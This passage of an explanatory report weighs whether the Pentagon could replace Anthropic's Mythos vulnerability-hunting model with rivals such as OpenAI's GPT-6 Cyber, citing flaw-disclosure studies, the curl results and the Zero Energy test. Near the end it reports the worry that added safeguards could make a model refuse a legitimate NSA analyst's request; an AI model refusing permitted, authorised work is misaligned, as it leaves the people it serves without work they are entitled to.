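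Results from real software are mixed. Serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million in free usage, and people who search much harder will find more with any competent model. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

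A study described by Mediafax tried to isolate the effect of Mythos by comparing 13 large American companies that had the model with 267 Chinese technology companies that did not. The American companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected. The increase was only about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large companies outside China. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate of Mythos's effect, because the 26 companies are more like the 13. But it measures disclosed flaws, many of which may not yet be patched.

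Zero Energy is also unlike the networks the Pentagon has to repair. Help Net Security notes that it is small and has no real users or old, neglected systems. Automated software protected its machines, but no security team was monitoring them. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards.

A model that scores twice as high as Mythos on CyScenarioBench will not necessarily find twice as many flaws in the Navy's payroll software, and engineers would still have to patch whatever it found. To choose a replacement, the NSA would need to run Mythos and the candidate on the same military code, with the same budget, and count the confirmed flaws, the false alarms and the patches that worked. The NSA has not published any such comparison.

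In response to the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to patch flaws within hours and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they cannot scan, patch or monitor. His advice would apply whichever model the Pentagon chose.

### Whether the Pentagon has adopted a rival's model

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it is using a model from OpenAI, xAI or Google to find and patch flaws.

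Officials did prepare for a replacement. In the spring, Rudd set up a task force across the NSA and Cyber Command to work out how models from several companies can run safely on the most highly classified networks. The Decoder, citing Politico, reported that the arrival of models like Mythos prompted the effort. The 1 May agreements also gave OpenAI, Google and SpaceX a way onto classified networks. But an agreement that lets staff use ChatGPT for planning or logistics does not show that anyone is using it to search military code.

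OpenAI now sells a closer substitute. On 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and patch vulnerabilities (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). The users it named were security teams at companies such as Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. Later that month OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced security AI, and NATO staff built and ran AI agents in an exercise with the company's help (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). Although the United States belongs to NATO, the alliance's choice of supplier does not mean the Pentagon has made the same choice.

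Switching to OpenAI might not end the problem of refusals either, because a contract that allows every lawful use does not by itself change how a model responds. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Cyber, which can break into networks, to be more cautious about what its users intend, and it added stricter safeguards against misuse. These precautions could lead the model to refuse a legitimate request from an NSA analyst, which is the kind of failure Michael feared from Claude.

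A strong competitor weakens the case for exempting Mythos from the removal order, because an exemption requires that no viable alternative exist. In April the NSA could say that no other model had finished The Last Ones. Now an office that wants to keep Mythos would have to show that OpenAI's models do worse on the office's own code, or that it needs a second company's model to catch what the first one misses.
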